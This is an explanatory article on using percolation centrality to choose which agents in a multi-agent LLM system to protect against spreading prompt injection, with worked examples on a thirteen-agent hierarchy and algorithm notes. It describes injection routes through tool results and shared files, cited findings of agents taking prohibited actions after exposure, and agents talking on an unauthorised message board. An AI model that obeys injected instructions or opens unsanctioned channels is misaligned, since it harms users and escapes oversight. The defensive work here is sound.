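# Percolation centrality for finding the AI agents whose compromise would spread harmful instructions furthest

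## How harmful instructions pass between AI agents

AI agents are language models that read messages or documents, use tools and write output that other agents may read. A harmful instruction that gets into one agent can turn up in its output and so reach the next. Anyone who defends a network of these agents has to decide which ones to protect first, and percolation centrality, a measure from network science, is one possible way to choose. It scores each node (here, an agent) by the share of shortest paths from infected sources that run through it, and gives more weight to paths that start at more heavily infected sources.

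### Agents and how they connect

A language model on its own turns text into text. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as having four parts: a language model, a set of tool calls it can make, a memory, and a rule that turns the history so far into the next action. The model reads the history and picks a tool call, such as a web search. The agent adds the call and its result to the history, and the model reads the longer history to pick the next call.

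Several agents form a multi-agent system when some of them read what others write. In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next. In a hub, one agent (usually called the orchestrator or coordinator) hands out tasks and collects results, and the others communicate only with it. A hierarchy stacks hubs, so the coordinator communicates with team leads and each lead with its own workers. In a mesh, every agent can write to every other. Thirteen agents have 12 links in a one-way chain, 156 in a mesh, and 24 in a hub, counting a link each way between the orchestrator and each worker, as *Agents that Matter* (2026) does.

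Hierarchies of this sort already run at a large scale. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, assigned hundreds of agents to write a web browser (Fortune, 2026). Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes the design Cursor settled on. A root planner breaks the user's instructions into tasks. When a planner's share of the work is large enough to divide, it spawns sub-planners, which can spawn their own. Workers carry out the tasks without messaging each other, and each sends one written handoff to the planner that requested the task. Most runs peaked at several hundred agents at a time, and over one week the system made about 10 million tool calls.

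Anthropic sells a coding agent with a comparable feature, which runs tens to hundreds of subagents in parallel within a single session (*Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code*). Anthropic released the feature in late May 2026 (*A harness for every task*, 2026). In one early job, hundreds of agents worked at the same time to translate the software project Bun from one programming language to another, with two reviewers on each file.

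A designer's diagram can leave out connections that matter. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a lead agent that delegates to specialists. This looks like a hub, but the specialists also share a file system, so two of them are directly connected if one reads a file the other wrote. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) notes more generally that a sparse star (another name for a hub) may still expose every agent to everything once all of them can read a common state. Cursor's workers exchange no messages, but Lin mentions that several agents sometimes edit the same file, so text can pass between them through the code. Agents can also form connections that no designer intended. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) recounts how OpenAI agents with independently assigned tasks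 exchanged information on an unauthorised message board, where outside investigators counted roughly 1,200 participants.

### From a hidden instruction to an infected agent

In the agent's loop, tool results go into the same history as the user's instructions, and the model reads all of it as text. The agent may therefore follow an instruction hidden in a web page, file or other content that it reads as data. This is called prompt injection.

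*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) traces one route through a six-agent system that analyses financial documents. The agent that checks compliance receives a tool result containing a hidden instruction. It works the instruction into its reasoning and sends the coordinator an approval it should not have given. The coordinator accepts the approval because it came from inside the system, and routes it onward without a second check. A filter on user input would not have caught this attack, because the instruction arrived in a tool result.

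In that example, a false result spreads. The instruction itself spreads only if an agent writes it, or something with the same effect, into output that another agent reads. Researchers have demonstrated this kind of spread since 2024.

The spread of a harmful instruction involves three events that are often confused. An agent is *exposed* once it has read content that carries the instruction, even if it does not act on it. It is *infected* once it has adopted the instruction and can pass it on. It has *infected another agent* only when an agent that read its output has also adopted the instruction. The chance that an exposed agent becomes infected is the uptake probability, q. If q is near zero, many agents can be exposed without an outbreak.

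Wu and colleagues measured how often exposure leads to adoption. They put agents through 20 scenarios with working tools and recorded whether the agents carried out prohibited actions. On normal tasks, agents did so in 0–5% of runs across four model set-ups. The figure rose to 40–95% when the researchers placed a record of harmful work already under way in the agent's context. It was 5 to 45 percentage points lower when they gave agents the same harmful goals as direct requests. So an agent's good behaviour in ordinary use, or even its refusal of an openly harmful request, is a poor guide to how it will act after exposure. The experiment did not measure whether the harmful work then spread to a second agent, so it gives a rough idea of only the first half of infection.

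*Mind Viruses* (2026) uses a stricter test, close to the definition of infection above. Its agents lose their conversation between sessions and rely on files for continuity. An agent counts as infected if its files contain both the substance of the harmful content and directives likely to make the agent spread it in its next session. The paper also gives a rule of thumb that the content tends to spread exponentially once agents interact with more than 1/p others, where p is the probability that each contact infects. At p = 0.25, the threshold is four contacts per agent, above which each infected agent infects more than one other on average.

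Harmful instructions can spread between agents that never message each other. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulates personal assistants that have private memories and no channel to each other. Their users exchange reports and notes, and ask their own assistants to read or write them. To pass a harmful instruction on, an assistant has to read it, retain it in memory, and reproduce it in a later document. In the larger simulations, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the instruction reached 60–80% of the agents, through chains of up to eight hand-offs. Those assistants were free to contact outside services. Strict limits on outbound traffic would remove the mechanism behind these results, so the percentages describe permissive deployments.

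### Why defenders have to choose

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber security agencies from five countries co-wrote, recommends controls at all points where information enters or leaves a system and strict boundaries on handoffs between agents.

Filtering messages at every agent boundary looks practical for a small system. Paul and Nandy did this with a filter that *sanitises* messages, meaning it removes or neutralises harmful instructions. The filter added 12 milliseconds per message and raised false alarms on 2.3% of harmless content. Together with message signing, it made a 15-message workflow take 4.7% longer.

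Those numbers are only a rough guide to how the filter would perform in a run of Cursor's size. Twelve milliseconds on each of 10 million tool calls adds up to about 33 hours, or a few minutes per agent when several hundred agents share it. False alarms are the bigger problem, because at a rate of 2.3% the filter would stop about 230,000 harmless results in a week. If the true rate were a tenth of that, someone would still have to deal with 23,000 alarms, or the system would have to discard the work. More careful checks take more time and money, because using a second language model to judge each message adds a model call per message.

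Lin's team at Cursor had a version of this problem with a check unrelated to security. The team had added an "integrator", a single agent that controlled the quality of all work before it went into the project. Hundreds of workers ended up waiting for the integrator, and the team removed it. Defenders face the same tradeoff, because a point that all traffic passes through is an attractive place for a filter, but a slow filter does the most damage there.

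*MESA* (Li, Domico and colleagues, 2026) considers an operator who can monitor only some of a system's communication channels and must rank them by priority before any attack has happened. Such a ranking is useful only if some channels are riskier than others. In the paper's tests, the top 20% of channels accounted, on average, for more than half of successful attacks. In a different setting, *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) found that who interacts with whom changes how easily a committed minority can tip a population of LLMs.

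Percolation centrality ranks agents, whereas Li and colleagues rank channels. Ranking agents is more natural when the defence is applied to an agent, such as giving it a more resistant model, taking away some of its tools or filtering everything it writes.

### Betweenness in a network of thirteen agents

Percolation centrality modifies an older measure, betweenness centrality, which is easier to learn first. Both operate on an *agent graph*, a network whose nodes are agents and whose directed edges run from each agent to the agents that read its output. An edge therefore points in the direction an instruction can travel. If a coordinator assigns a task to a worker, an edge runs from the coordinator to the worker, and if the worker reports back, a second edge runs the other way. A shared file creates an edge from each agent that writes to it to each agent that reads what was written. Li and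 colleagues keep only the edges whose messages an agent consumes before the system produces its final output.

An agent's out-degree is the number of agents that read its output, and its in-degree is the number of agents whose output it reads. A *shortest path* from one agent to another is a route that follows the direction of each edge and uses the fewest edges. There can be more than one.

Betweenness centrality is the share of shortest paths between all pairs of other nodes that run through a given node. For an agent v in a graph of N agents:

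$$B(v) = \frac{1}{(N-1)(N-2)} \sum_{s \neq v \neq t} \frac{\sigma_{st}(v)}{\sigma_{st}}$$

Here s and t are two different agents, σ_st is the number of shortest paths from s to t, and σ_st(v) is the number of those that pass through v. If there are two shortest paths from s to t and v lies on one of them, the pair contributes one half. If no path runs from s to t, the pair contributes nothing. The fraction in front divides by the number of ordered pairs that exclude v, which keeps the score between 0 and 1. The pairs are ordered because, when edges are directed, the shortest paths from t to s may not be the reverse of those from s to t.

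In this example, one coordinator is linked to three team leads, each lead is linked to three workers, and messages pass both ways. The network has 13 agents and 24 directed edges, the same shape as a small Cursor run with a root planner, sub-planners and workers. Each agent has exactly one shortest path to every other agent, so every pair contributes either 0 or 1. For any agent being scored, the other 12 form 12 × 11 = 132 ordered pairs.

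The coordinator lies on a path exactly when the path starts in one team and ends in another. Each of the three teams has four members, including its lead, so such a path can start at any of 12 agents and end at any of the 8 agents in the other two teams. That gives 96 pairs and a score of 96/132 = 0.727.

A team lead connects its three workers to the nine agents outside the team, which gives 3 × 9 = 27 pairs in each direction, or 54 in total. It also connects the workers to each other, which adds 3 × 2 = 6. The lead therefore connects 60 of the 132 ordered pairs of other agents, for a score of 60/132 = 0.455. A worker exchanges messages only with its lead, so no path between two other agents runs through it, and it scores 0.

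| Position | Number of agents | Out-degree | Ordered pairs whose path runs through it | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 1 | 3 | 96 | 0.727 |
| Team lead | 3 | 4 | 60 | 0.455 |
| Worker | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Degree and betweenness rank different agents first. Four agents read each lead's output and only three read the coordinator's, so a defender who protected the agent with the highest degree would pick a lead. The coordinator has the highest betweenness because it is the only link between teams.

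These scores depend heavily on which edges the graph contains. If tasks go down the hierarchy but no reports come back up, nothing reaches the coordinator and its betweenness falls to 0. Each lead then lies only on the three paths from the coordinator to that lead's workers, so it scores 3/132 = 0.023. If all thirteen agents instead read and write one shared file, every agent is a single edge away from every other, so no path needs an intermediary and all thirteen score 0. A defender who worked from the organisation chart would still guard the coordinator in both cases, even though its score is 0.

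The workers' score of zero may also be misleading. Workers are often the agents that open web pages and outside documents, so a harmful instruction may well enter through them, and an infected worker can pass it to its lead. Betweenness doesn't measure this risk because it counts paths that run through an agent but not paths that begin there. It also treats all starting points alike, so the coordinator scores 0.727 whether every agent is clean or one whole team is already infected.

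## What percolation centrality measures

Percolation centrality adjusts betweenness for where the infection is. Piraveenan, Prokopenko and Hossain proposed it in *Percolation Centrality* (2013) for any contagion that spreads over a network, such as a disease or a computer virus. They intended it for people who must decide where to place limited resources during an outbreak, such as when there are only enough medical staff for a few of many towns.

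### The formula

Each agent i has an infection score x_i, from 0 for a clean agent to 1 for a fully infected one. In a network of towns, the score could be the share of residents who are ill. Piraveenan and colleagues take the scores as given and leave it to the user to obtain them. In a graph of N agents, the percolation centrality of agent v is

$$PC(v) = \frac{1}{N-2} \sum_{s \neq v \neq r} \frac{\sigma_{sr}(v)}{\sigma_{sr}} \cdot \frac{x_s}{\left[\sum_i x_i\right] - x_v}$$

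Here s is the source of a path and r is its target. The fraction with the σ terms is the same as in betweenness.

The fraction with the x terms is the weight of the source, which is the source's infection score divided by the total of all infection scores except v's. A clean source has weight 0, so its paths drop out of the sum. The weights of the remaining sources add up to 1.

Neither the source nor v can be a target, so each source has N − 2 possible targets, and dividing by N − 2 keeps the result between 0 and 1. Agent v scores 1 if infected agents can reach every target and all the shortest paths to those targets run through v, and 0 if none of them do.

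The calculation is easier in two steps. Take one source at a time, and find the share of its N − 2 targets that it reaches through v:

$$D_s(v) = \frac{1}{N-2} \sum_{r \neq s,v} \frac{\sigma_{sr}(v)}{\sigma_{sr}}$$

Then average these shares over the sources, using the weights:

$$PC(v) = \sum_{s \neq v} \frac{x_s}{\sum_{i \neq v} x_i} \, D_s(v)$$

Percolation centrality is therefore a weighted average, across sources, of how much v relays for each one. Most of its properties, including the awkward ones, follow from this.

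### Scores in the thirteen-agent network

In the thirteen-agent network, the shares D take only a few values. Any source other than the coordinator reaches 8 of its 11 possible targets through the coordinator, because eight agents belong to the other two teams. A team lead relays to all 11 targets when the source is one of its own workers, but only to its own three workers, or 3 of 11 targets, when the source is any other agent. Workers do not relay to any targets.

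Suppose one worker in the first team is fully infected and the other twelve agents are clean. That worker has all the weight, so each agent's score is the share of the worker's shortest paths to the other 11 agents that pass through it. The worker's lead scores 11/11 = 1, the coordinator 8/11 = 0.727, and each of the other two leads 3/11 = 0.273. Betweenness would rank the coordinator first, but percolation centrality ranks the worker's lead first because the instruction must pass through that lead to reach anyone else.

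If a worker in the second team is also fully infected, each infected worker has a weight of one half. The coordinator relays to 8 targets for each of them and still scores 0.727. The first team's lead relays to 11 targets for its own worker and 3 for the other, an average of 7, so it scores 7/11 = 0.636. The second team's lead scores the same and the third team's lead stays at 0.273, so the coordinator ranks first again.

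A short formula covers all such cases. Let w be the proportion of the total infection score, leaving out the lead's own, that sits with the lead's three workers. Then

$$PC(\text{lead}) = \frac{3}{11} + \frac{8}{11}\,w$$

A lead outranks the coordinator when w is above 5/8. If both infected workers are in the same team, w is 1 for their lead, and every relay scores the same as with one infected worker. If they are in different teams, w is 0.5 for each of their leads, so the coordinator outranks both. If the second of these workers is only half infected (x = 0.5), w is 0.667 for the first worker's lead, which scores 0.758 and outranks the coordinator.

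The coordinator relays to 8 of the 11 targets for every possible source, so its score is 8/11, or 0.727, however the sources are weighted. This is also its score under betweenness, and it stays the same even if the whole first team is infected. In this network, the infection scores can change only how the leads rank relative to each other and to the coordinator.

### Equal infection, a single source, and none

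If all agents have the same positive infection score, every source has weight 1/(N − 1) and the formula becomes the one for betweenness. In the example, three of the twelve agents other than a given lead are its workers, so w is 1/4 and the lead's score equals its betweenness, 5/11, or about 0.455.

Piraveenan and colleagues simulated an outbreak on a network of 39 people from a study of gonorrhoea in Alberta. At the start, nodes on paths leading out from the first case had the highest scores. Once everyone was infected, the scores matched betweenness exactly. In a larger simulated network, some nodes scored more than three times their betweenness at the critical stage of the spread. Percolation centrality therefore adds the most information beyond betweenness early in an outbreak, when infection is concentrated in a few places.

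A user can also get betweenness by accident. The code in *Percolation centrality measures*, part of the NetworkX software library for analysing networks, assigns a score of 1 to any node whose infection attribute the user has not set. If someone marks the infected worker with a 1 and leaves the other twelve agents blank, the program treats all thirteen as fully infected.

Betweenness comes up again when the defender does not know where an infection will start. Treat each of the other N − 1 agents in turn as the only source, calculate v's score each time, and take the average:

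$$\frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{s \neq v} D_s(v) = B(v)$$

For a team lead, three of the twelve possible sources give a score of 1 and nine give 3/11. The average is (3 × 11 + 9 × 3)/(12 × 11) = 60/132 = 0.455. So if no agent is infected yet and every starting point is equally likely, percolation centrality adds nothing to betweenness. It needs some information about where infection is or is likely to enter.

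When no agent is infected, every weight is 0/0, and Piraveenan and colleagues set percolation centrality to zero. The coordinator's centrality therefore jumps from 0 to 0.727 when every agent's infection score rises from zero to 0.001.

The same division by zero occurs when exactly one agent is infected, a case that matters more to a defender. The other agents get sensible scores, but for the infected agent, everyone else's infection levels add up to zero, so the formula again gives 0/0. Piraveenan and colleagues derive their single-source result only for the other nodes. NetworkX divides without checking for zero, so with ordinary Python numbers the calculation stops with an error.

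Setting the missing score to zero would avoid the error but be misleading. The coordinator can write directly to three leads and reach all nine workers through them. If it were the only infected agent, it would still score 0, the same as a clean worker, while each lead would score 0.273.

More generally, an agent's own infection never enters its own score, because the formula excludes the agent as a source and takes its infection out of the total. Piraveenan and colleagues' formula therefore doesn't reflect the intuition, stated in their introduction, that an infected node has more impact than a clean one with identical connections. For example, if the first team's lead and a worker in the third team are both infected, the infected lead scores 0.273, the same as the clean lead of the second team.

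Excluding v's infection from the total is still the right choice for a measure of relaying. Suppose a worker and its lead are both infected. All paths from the worker run through the lead, so the lead scores 1. If the total included the lead's own infection, the lead's score would fall to 0.5, below the coordinator's 0.727, just because the lead was infected.

### Faint suspicion counts as much as proof

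Multiplying every infection score by the same positive number doesn't change any agent's percolation centrality, because the number cancels from the numerator and denominator of the weight. For example, if a monitor gives one worker an infection score of 0.02 and everyone else 0, the worker's lead has a percolation centrality of 1, the coordinator 0.727 and the other leads 0.273. They would have the same centralities if someone had confirmed that the worker was fully infected.

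This is reasonable if the defender has already decided to act and only wants to know where, but it's a problem if anyone reads the score as a level of danger. A lead's score of 1 could mean that its worker is certainly infected or that the worker is the only agent under any suspicion. The sum of the infection scores distinguishes the two cases, so a defender needs to see it alongside the ranking.

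Adding the same number to every infection score changes the result. Suppose the infected worker has a score of 1 and the monitor gives each of the twelve clean agents a background score of 0.1. The worker's team now holds a smaller share of the total infection score, and its lead's percolation centrality falls from 1 to 0.688, below the coordinator's. The lead falls behind the coordinator once the background score passes 1/13, or about 0.077.

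A monitor that underrates every agent by the same factor doesn't change the ranking, but small scores spread over many clean agents can change which agent ranks first. This effect grows with the size of the network, because the background scores of more clean agents add up.

### A version that also weighs the target

The formula gives full weight to a path between two infected agents, although the target already has the infection. Piraveenan and colleagues noted that such a path may be irrelevant to further spread, and offered an extension in which a path counts only if its source is more infected than its target:

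$$PC_{sd}(v) = \sum_{s \neq v \neq r} \frac{\sigma_{sr}(v)}{\sigma_{sr}} \cdot \frac{\max(0,\, x_s - x_r)}{\sum_{u \neq v \neq w} \max(0,\, x_u - x_w)}$$

The weight of a path is the source's infection score minus the target's, or zero if the difference is negative. The denominator is the sum of these weights over all ordered pairs that exclude v, so after division the weights again sum to 1 and the formula needs no separate division by N − 2. *Efficient Parallel Algorithms for Computing Percolation Centrality* calls the two measures the *source-based* and *source-destination* variants.

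In the earlier example with two infected workers in different teams, there are two infected agents and ten clean ones besides the coordinator, so 2 × 10 = 20 pairs count. Each infected worker reaches seven clean agents through the coordinator, because one of the eight agents in the other teams is infected. That makes 2 × 7 = 14 pairs connected through the coordinator, so its score is 14/20 = 0.70.

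The lead of an affected team relays from its own infected worker to ten clean targets. It also relays from the other affected team's infected worker to the two clean workers it leads, so it scores 12/20 = 0.60. The lead of the clean team relays from each infected worker to the three clean workers it leads, so it scores 6/20 = 0.30.

These are small changes from the source-based scores. The two measures move further apart as more agents become infected:

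| Fully infected agents | Variant | Coordinator | First team's lead | Second team's lead | Third team's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One worker in the first team | Source-based | 0.727 | 1 | 0.273 | 0.273 |
| | Source-destination | 0.727 | 1 | 0.273 | 0.273 |
| One worker in each of the first two teams | Source-based | 0.727 | 0.636 | 0.636 | 0.273 |
| | Source-destination | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
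| The whole first team, including its lead | Source-based | 0.727 | 1 | 0.273 | 0.273 |
| | Source-destination | 1 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| All thirteen agents | Source-based | 0.727 | 0.455 | 0.455 | 0.455 |
| | Source-destination | 0/0 | 0/0 | 0/0 | 0/0 |

The advantage of the source-destination variant shows when a whole team is infected. It gives the coordinator a score of 1 because every path from the team to the other clean agents passes through the coordinator. The source-based variant gives the coordinator 0.727 because it also counts paths between infected team members, which don't pass through the coordinator.

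The source-destination variant uses differences between infection scores, so a uniform background score has no effect on it. With the infected worker at 1 and everyone else at 0.1, the worker's lead agent still scores 1. But differences work poorly when infection scores represent probabilities. If two agents each have an independent 50% chance of being infected, there is a 25% chance that the source is infected and the target is clean, yet the formula gives the path between them no weight.

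This variant does not turn into betweenness as infection saturates the network, because when all agents are equally infected, their infection levels do not differ and the result is 0/0. The two variants agree when there is a single infected source, so averaging over all single sources gives betweenness for this variant too. The sole infected agent still has no defined score.

Piraveenan and colleagues used the source-based variant in all their simulations, including their tests of immunisation, and left the source-destination variant for later work. Researchers working on algorithms then adopted the source-destination variant as the definition. *Estimating the Percolation Centrality of Large Networks through Pseudo-dimension Theory* (de Lima, da Silva and Vignatti, 2019) and *Fast Estimation of Percolation Centrality* (Cruciani, 2024) both define percolation centrality by the difference between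 source and target and attribute that definition to the 2013 paper.

Both papers also divide every score by n(n − 1), where n is the number of nodes. This doesn't change the ranking, but it makes the scores smaller. In a network of thirteen agents, a score of 0.60 becomes 0.0038. Cruciani and Pellegrina (2025), in *Fast Percolation Centrality Approximation with Importance Sampling*, keep the source-destination weights but drop the extra division, so scores are again on a scale from 0 to 1.

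NetworkX computes the source-based variant, and the Zoo of Centralities, an online encyclopedia of centrality measures, gives only that formula. Two programs that report "percolation centrality" can therefore give different results on the same data even if neither has a bug. The source-based variant was once faster to compute, but Jana, Chandramouli and Kothapalli have since found a faster algorithm for the other variant.

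### Random walks and edges

Both variants count only shortest paths. Piraveenan and colleagues pointed out that a contagion does not have to take the shortest route, and sketched a random-walk version that they did not test. It treats the network as an electrical circuit in which every link has the same resistance. One unit of current flows from s to r, and the amount that passes through v replaces the count of shortest paths through v. The source weights stay the same.

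The shortest-path and current-flow versions give the same result in the thirteen-agent hierarchy, because there is only one route between any two agents. They differ once the network contains a loop. Suppose the infected worker in the first team shares a file with one worker in the second team, and each reads what the other writes. The infected worker can now reach the second team's lead in two steps through the file, or in three through the first lead and the coordinator. The shortest-path version counts only the two-step route. Current divides in inverse proportion to the length of the routes, so three fifths of it takes the shorter route and two fifths takes the longer one.

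| Agent | No shared file | Shared file, shortest paths | Shared file, random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First team's lead | 1 | 0.636 | 0.582 |
| Coordinator | 0.727 | 0.364 | 0.545 |
| Second team's lead | 0.273 | 0.182 | 0.436 |
| Worker sharing the file | 0 | 0.273 | 0.400 |
| Third team's lead | 0.273 | 0.273 | 0.273 |

When only shortest paths count, the extra link halves the coordinator's score and makes a worker that had scored 0 as important a relay as the third team's lead. The coordinator's score falls less in the random-walk version, because some current still takes the longer route. That version treats the graph as a circuit with no one-way links, so it does not apply directly to a graph in which one agent reads another's output but never replies.

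A defender who wants to rank channels instead of agents needs a score for edges. Durón, Kravitz and Brio (2025), in *Edge percolation centrality*, provide one by moving the infection scores from nodes to edges:

$$EPC(e) = \frac{|E|-1}{|V|(|V|-1)} \sum_{a \neq b} \frac{\sigma_{ab}(e)}{\sigma_{ab}} \cdot \frac{x_{first}}{\left[\sum_i x_i\right] - x_e}$$

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of nodes and edges, a and b are the ends of a path, and x_first is the infection score of the first edge on that path. If all edges are equally infected, the result is edge betweenness, the share of shortest paths that use a given edge.

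In the example, suppose the only infected edge is the one from a worker to its lead. The edge from that lead up to the coordinator carries the worker's paths to nine agents and scores 23 × 9/156 = 1.33. Each edge from the coordinator down to another lead scores 0.59. The ranking is sensible, but the scores can exceed 1 and are not comparable with those for agents. The formula again fails for the sole infected edge, where it divides a positive number by zero because that edge is the first on some of its own paths.

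Durón and colleagues simulated an outbreak on the same Alberta network of 39 people. Averaged over 40 time steps, the edge scores ranked the edges almost as edge betweenness did, with a rank correlation of 0.92 (1 would mean identical rankings). The average includes the late steps, when the two measures converge, so it probably understates how much they differ early on, when a defender could still limit the spread. Even so, the network's structure can account for most of a percolation score.

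### The difference from percolation theory

Percolation theory is older and much broader than percolation centrality, and took its name from a 1957 paper by Broadbent and Hammersley. *Percolation on complex networks* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduces it with a porous stone in water. Each pair of neighbouring pores connects with probability p, and the question is whether water can reach the core through connected pores. In a very large system, all clusters of connected pores are small until p passes a threshold, where one cluster abruptly comes to span the stone. On a square grid with random links between neighbouring points, the threshold is exactly 1/2.

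The same mathematics describes epidemics, where p is the chance that an infected individual infects a neighbour. In a large network with randomly placed links, the threshold for p is one divided by the average number of links per node. *Mind Viruses* gives an equivalent rule of thumb, that harmful content spreads widely once agents interact with more than 1/p others.

Piraveenan and colleagues conjecture that percolation centrality converges on betweenness in a sharp transition, at about the point where the infected cluster becomes comparable in size with the whole network. But their formula does not include the probability that an exposed agent adopts the instruction. It ranks relays using the current infection scores and the shortest paths, and does not estimate whether an outbreak will happen or how large it will be. If one worker is infected, its lead scores 1 whether exposed agents adopt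 the instruction nine times in ten or once in a thousand.

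## Infection scores, the agent graph and the computation

To use the formula, a defender needs an infection score for every agent and a graph showing which agents read each other's output. Piraveenan and colleagues leave the choice of scores to the user. An AI agent has nothing as easy to count as a town's sick residents, so the defender has to decide what the scores stand for.

### Where the scores come from

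The simplest infection scores are binary. An investigator gives a 1 to each agent found to have adopted a harmful instruction and a 0 to every other agent. The zeros are less reliable, because they cover both agents the investigator has cleared and agents nobody has examined yet.

A detector can supply probabilities instead, once its alarms are converted using Bayes's rule. Suppose 1% of agents are infected, and a monitor flags 50% of infected agents and 10% of clean ones. A flagged agent then has a 4.8% chance of being infected, and an unflagged agent has a 0.56% chance. If the monitor flags one worker in the thirteen-agent network, using these probabilities as infection scores gives the worker's lead a percolation centrality of 0.666, below the coordinator's 0.727. The lead would rank first if the worker's infection score were 13 times everyone else's, but here it is only 8.6 times. Scoring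 the flagged worker 1 and every other agent 0 would have put the lead first, with a centrality of 1.

A defender can also use a confirmed infection to assign scores to the agents around it. Cruciani and Pellegrina had no real infection data for their test networks, so in one set of tests they gave a few nodes a score of 1 and every other node a score of 1/4 raised to the power of its distance from the nearest of those nodes. This assumes that each node infects a neighbour with probability 1/4. With one infected worker in the thirteen-agent network, the worker's lead has a percolation centrality of 0.931 under this method and still ranks first.

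Before an attack, the defender can estimate where one is likely to enter. The obvious entry points are agents that read web pages, incoming email or uploaded files. If three workers read 600, 300 and 100 outside documents a day, their scores could be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If harmful instructions are equally common in all documents, the defender doesn't need to know the rate, because it cancels out. If one source is ten times as risky as the others, each of its documents should count ten times.

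### Scores as chances of being the entry point

Estimates of this kind give percolation centrality an exact meaning. Suppose an attack enters through exactly one agent, and x_i is the probability that it is agent i. The scores then add up to 1, so the total without agent v's score is 1 − x_v. The weight of a source s becomes

$$\frac{x_s}{1 - x_v} = \Pr(s \text{ is the entry point} \mid v \text{ is not})$$

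The percolation centrality of v is therefore the expected share of targets that the entry point reaches through v, given that the attack starts somewhere else. It leaves out v's own chance of being the entry point.

This matters when an agent both relays messages and reads untrusted content. Suppose the first team's lead opens outside documents itself and has a 60% chance of being the entry point. Its three workers have a combined chance of 30%, and one worker in the second team has the remaining 10%. An attack that does not start at the lead then has a 75% chance of starting at one of the lead's workers. The lead's score is 0.818, which is higher than the coordinator's.

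But the lead's score describes only the 40% of cases in which the attack starts elsewhere. Multiplying it by 1 − x_v gives 0.327, the expected share of targets the lead relays to across all cases. The coordinator cannot be the entry point in this example, so its score stays at 0.727. A defender comparing relays before an attack should use the multiplied scores and consider the lead's 60% chance of starting the outbreak separately.

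The interpretation is exact only for a single entry point. If several agents may be infected at once, as when the infection scores are a detector's probabilities, the result is a ratio of two expected values, which generally differs from the expected value of the ratio.

### What one missed infection does

Suppose an investigator confirms that a worker in the first team is infected but misses an infected worker in the second. The first team's lead then ranks first, but the coordinator would rank first if both infections were entered.

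The mistake lets the instruction reach more clean agents. Suppose that the defender has only one filter, which removes the instruction from everything a single agent writes, and that every other exposed agent adopts the instruction and passes it on. The table gives the number of clean agents the instruction would then reach.

| Agent with the filter | Only the first worker infected | Both workers infected |
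|---|---|---|
| First team's lead | 1 | 9 |
| Coordinator | 4 | 7 |

Filtering the lead is the better choice if the investigator found everything, and the worse one if not.

Expressing this doubt requires a probability rather than a yes-or-no score. If the second worker has a score of y, the coordinator ranks above the lead when y exceeds 0.6. Counting exposures directly gives the same threshold, since the expected number is 1 + 8y with the filter on the lead and 4 + 3y with the filter on the coordinator. So in this small case, with a perfect filter and certain uptake, the higher-ranked agent is the right one to filter if the probabilities are right.

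### Drawing the agent graph

The defender can take the edges from the system's configuration, which lists the permitted channels between agents, or from its logs, which record the messages actually sent. The two can give very different rankings. Suppose the configuration lets the coordinator and every worker message each other directly, but they never do. In a graph built from the configuration, an infected worker reaches the coordinator in one step, bypassing its lead, so these unused channels lower the lead's score from 1 to 0.091.

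Logs have the opposite weakness. They omit channels that agents haven't used yet, and an infected agent may be the first to use one. Neither source is likely to show a channel that agents set up without permission. Heavy traffic may also overstate a channel's importance if the receiving agent doesn't rely on what it reads there. It seems sensible to calculate the scores on both graphs. If the same agent ranks first on both, the defender doesn't need to choose between the graphs.

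It is easy to point the edges the wrong way, because many diagrams draw an arrow from an agent to a document it fetches, while a harmful instruction travels from the document to the agent. Betweenness scores can't be used to detect this error, since they stay the same when every edge is reversed. Percolation centrality can change, because it weights each path by the infection score of the agent where the path starts. In a one-way chain of four agents with only the first infected, the second agent scores 1 and the third 0.5. If the arrows are reversed, the infected agent can't reach any other agent, and all the defined scores are 0.

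A shared file or memory can be represented as a node instead of as direct edges from writers to readers. If thirteen agents all read and write one file, every agent scores 0 when the graph uses direct edges. Adding a node for the file requires only 26 edges and gives the file a score of 1 when any one agent is infected, which identifies the file as the thing to guard. The file node can also have its own infection score, which is useful because a file may keep infecting readers after someone has cleaned up the agent that wrote to it.

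But the extra node adds a step to the route through the file. In the earlier example of two workers in different teams who share a file, the route through the file to the second team's lead becomes as long as the route through the coordinator, so the coordinator's score rises from 0.364 to 0.458. Giving each edge between agents a length of 2 and each edge to or from the file a length of 1 removes the distortion.

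A graph of a whole day's traffic can contain paths that no instruction could have followed, because it ignores the order of messages. If a lead reports to the coordinator at nine o'clock and reads a worker's message at ten, the graph contains a path from the worker to the coordinator, even though the worker's message came too late to affect the report. One remedy is to draw a new graph for each short period. Another is to give each agent a separate node for each period, with an edge from each node to the same agent's next one if the agent keeps its memory. The second method preserves the order of events but multiplies the size of the graph.

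Changes to the graph take longer to process than changes to the scores. *Efficient Computation of Percolation Centrality in Static and Dynamic Networks* (Jana, 2022) found that updating old results was 63 times faster than recalculating them when 100 infection scores changed, but only 1.6 times faster when 100 edges changed. New infection scores don't change the shortest paths, so a program can store how much each agent relays for each source and redo only the weighting. The paths do change in a system that keeps creating and retiring agents.

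### Calculating the scores

The direct method finds the shortest paths between all pairs of agents, then goes through every pair again for each agent it scores. The work grows with the cube of the number of agents. Brandes (2001), in *A Faster Algorithm for Betweenness Centrality*, found a way to avoid the second part, and Piraveenan and colleagues adapted it to the source-based variant of their measure. It works as follows:

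1. Start at one source s and search outwards, one edge at a time. For each agent, record its distance from s, the number of shortest paths that lead to it, and its predecessors, meaning the agents immediately before it on those paths.
2. Go back through the agents from the farthest to the nearest. For each agent w, credit its predecessors with 1 for w itself, plus all the credit that w has already collected. If w has several predecessors, divide the credit in proportion to the number of shortest paths that come through each.
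3. Multiply the credit of each agent v, other than s, by the weight of s in v's score. Add the result to v's running total.
4. Repeat for every source, then divide each total by N − 2.

In symbols, the credit that v collects in the second step is

$$\delta_s(v) = \sum_{w:\, v \text{ precedes } w} \frac{\sigma_{sv}}{\sigma_{sw}} \bigl(1 + \delta_s(w)\bigr)$$

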